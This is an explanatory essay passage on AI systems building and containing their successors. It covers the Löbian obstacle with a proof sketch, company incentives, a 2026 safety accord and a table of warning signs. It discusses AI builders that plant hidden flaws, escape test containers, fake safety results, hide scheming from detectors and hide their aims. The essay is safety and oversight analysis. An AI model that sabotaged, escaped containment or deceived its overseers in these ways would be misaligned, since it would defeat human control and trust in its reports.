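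A result from probability theory shows how valuable such a basin would be. Suppose the chain has a safety margin between 0 and 1, where 0 means an unrecoverable catastrophe, and each handoff may raise or lower the margin but does not lower it on average. If the margin is 0.9 today, its average at any later date is at least 0.9. Because the margin can never exceed 1, the chance that it is still above 0 is also at least 0.9, so the chain has at least a 90% chance of never failing, however long it goes on. But with a fixed risk at every handoff, a long enough chain is almost certain to fail. The argument came up in an online discussion of Yudkowsky's work, where one participant thought it mostly restated the problem, since it gives no way to keep the margin from falling.

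The Redwood essay expresses fair confidence that something like the basin exists, but also says it is unclear how it works, how easy it is to reach and "whether this is real". If the basin is not real, people could still hand over other tasks, but not the work of making later handoffs safe. The essay's guess is that, after a good start and with about a month's lead over outside dangers, AI systems would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks. But it mostly assumes that somebody has already made sure the first systems are not scheming. Its optimism therefore applies to a company that already has a trustworthy builder, and it offers little help in finding out whether a builder is trustworthy.

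### What a model can prove about its successor

Machine-checked proofs can show that a gate is secure against any attacker, but mathematical logic limits what a proof that N+1 is a safe builder can do. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) describes a problem, which it calls the Löbian obstacle, that arises when AI systems approve the construction of similar systems.

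Suppose model N will approve N+1 only if it can prove that everything N+1 does will be safe. N+1 will act only when it has proved, in the same proof system, that the action is safe. N cannot check N+1's actions one by one in advance. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which presents a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains that a model able to predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. So N needs a general argument:

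- Whenever N+1 acts, it has a proof that the action is safe.
- Whatever the proof system proves is true.
- Therefore everything N+1 does is safe.

N cannot prove the middle line. According to Löb's theorem, if a proof system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can already prove P. To vouch for all of N+1's possible conclusions, N would first have to prove every one of them, including the false ones.

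The proof of the theorem is short. Assume that the system proves "if P is provable, then P".

1. Logicians know how to construct a sentence, L, that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P".
2. Suppose L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then P" is provable too. The system can also prove that L is provable, by checking the proof. Putting these together, P is provable. The system can follow this reasoning, so it proves "if L is provable, then P is provable".
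3. By the assumption, it also proves "if L is provable, then P".
4. But that is equivalent to L, so the system has now proved L.
5. The system can therefore prove that L is provable, and by step 3 it proves P.

N can avoid the obstacle by using a stronger proof system than its successor. If N's system is N+1's plus an axiom stating that everything provable in N+1's system is true, N can justify handing the work to N+1. But N+1 then needs a successor with a still weaker system, so a chain that starts with ten such axioms can make only ten handoffs. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid this limit, but thought they had only partly solved the underlying problem.

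*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the second agent think but not act, or restricting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite. A company could similarly let N+1 propose changes to the containment while something else decides whether to accept them.

### What the obstacle means for engineers

Löb's theorem does not prevent a company from proving that a particular gate or kernel meets its specification. The engineers can run that proof through a checker, so they don't need a guarantee that everything the model might prove is true. They do have to trust the checker and its axioms, and their reasons for doing so come from outside the proof system.

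The theorem also allows for a stronger builder. A company could require N+1 to submit a new proof with every change it makes to the containment. Amin makes a similar proposal for programs that modify themselves in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, and argues that engineers could then prove properties of the whole system even as it changes. The checker and the specification would stay the same from one builder to the next, so nobody would need to prove that the new builder is trustworthy. This works only for the parts of the job that a specification can describe.

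*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows that no universal procedure can certify whether a proposed modification improves an AI agent. A company can still automate approval by rejecting any change without a proof that it is an improvement, but it will also reject some good changes.

The obstacle is also less relevant to systems that deal in probabilities. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They prove, for example, that one kind of idealised agent never strictly prefers a plan in which it modifies itself. For every such plan, another produces the same outward behaviour without the modification, and they assume that only outward behaviour affects the result. They find this unsatisfying because the agent makes all its choices at once and never has to trust a later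 version whose choices it cannot predict. They say such theorems are still far from offering significant practical advice.

Today's language models also don't require a proof before they act. Fallenstein and Soares doubted that real AI systems would rely entirely on proofs, but studied proofs as the best available model of abstract reasoning. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that such limits constrain AI systems that improve themselves but do not rule them out. A company can have proofs about the container, but it will have to judge the next builder on evidence, with all the difficulties that the AISI researchers describe.

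### Would a company stop?

A company could carry on even with good evidence that it should stop. One critic of plans to use AI for alignment research points out that AI companies already employ many people but assign only a small share of them to alignment. The critic sees no reason to expect a different split when the workers are AI models. Companies also say they have to improve their models quickly to remain competitive, and the leading company will probably have a rival only a few months behind.

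A reply to the critic argues that spending a small share of resources on alignment might be enough. If a company always spends 5% on it, that 5% will produce more work as the company's models improve. Alignment research might even gain more from better models than capabilities research does, because a shortage of computing power may hold capabilities research back more. According to the reply, more effort would still help, and a pause of even a few years at about human level would improve the situation enormously, though such a pause seems unlikely.

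Redwood Research's essay raises similar doubts about companies, warning that they may use safety as an excuse to keep making models more capable, and that a developer might even deploy a model it knows to be scheming. Nobody knows how much extra work it would take to keep each new generation trustworthy. The essay considers everything from a negligible amount to ten times the effort that goes into capabilities. Near the top of that range, a company spending 5% on this work would fall hopelessly behind.

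OpenAI's Superalignment programme is a discouraging precedent. The company planned to run it for four years but dissolved the team after ten months, in May 2024.

A company may also hand over control without deciding to. Clymer describes a researcher whose AI agents complete 10,000 four-hour tasks every day, as much work as 5,000 people do in eight-hour days. The researcher still has to approve each release, but can no longer tell whether the agents are faking their safety results.

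Outside pressure has grown since the summer's incidents. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a safety accord with President Trump. In October, the government's new AI task force told the companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies and the task force agreed on the first deadlines. Each company has until the end of the year to form an internal team and hire an external auditor, both to monitor the safety of its models (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are to follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

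These commitments have little legal force. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding", and Faisal notes that it carries no penalty for missing a date. The companies will also choose their own auditors. An outside auditor could still be useful at a handoff if the company lets it examine evidence that neither the builder nor the company's managers selected. None of the four deadlines by itself sets out when a company must not promote a model.

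### Signs that a handoff should not go ahead

A company can decide in advance what would make it stop handing work to the next model. It is more likely to follow a rule it wrote before the new model was ready and anyone had announced a launch date. Each condition a handoff depends on can fail in a way that staff or auditors could observe.

| The handoff depends on | Sign that the company should stop |
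|---|---|
| A builder too weak to hide sabotage | In a staged test, the builder plants flaws that the usual reviewers miss |
| A container that holds a model as capable as its builder | A copy of the builder gets out of a test copy of the container |
| A small step in ability | The new model scores higher on hacking tests than the engineers had prepared for |
| The assumptions behind the proofs | Someone finds a much better attack on the container's cryptography, or a new leak in its hardware |
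| Several independent reasons to trust the new model | Dropping one shared assumption raises the estimated risk above the company's limit |
| Reviewers who can judge the safety research | Reviewers miss errors that colleagues have planted in it |
| A detector that still works | The detector finds signs of scheming, and they vanish only after the company trains the model to stop showing them |
| Accurate records of the new model's behaviour | Logs kept outside the container disagree with those kept inside |
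| People who are willing to stop | Staff leave a serious alarm unresolved past its time limit, or managers waive a check to meet a deadline |

The AISI researchers propose a version of the test with planted errors, in which one team has an agent hide mistakes in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. The researchers leave this test to future work, so nobody yet knows what score would be good enough.

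The company should respond differently to each sign. If a copy of the builder escapes from the test container, the company should repair the container before running the new model at all. If reviewers cannot judge the research on the new model's aims, the container may still be sound. The company can then keep using the new model inside it and retain the old builder, though the old builder will fall further behind the models it has to contain.

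A model that hides its aims well enough may produce none of these signs. So the company also has to stop if its tests could not distinguish such a model from a trustworthy one, even if every result looks good.
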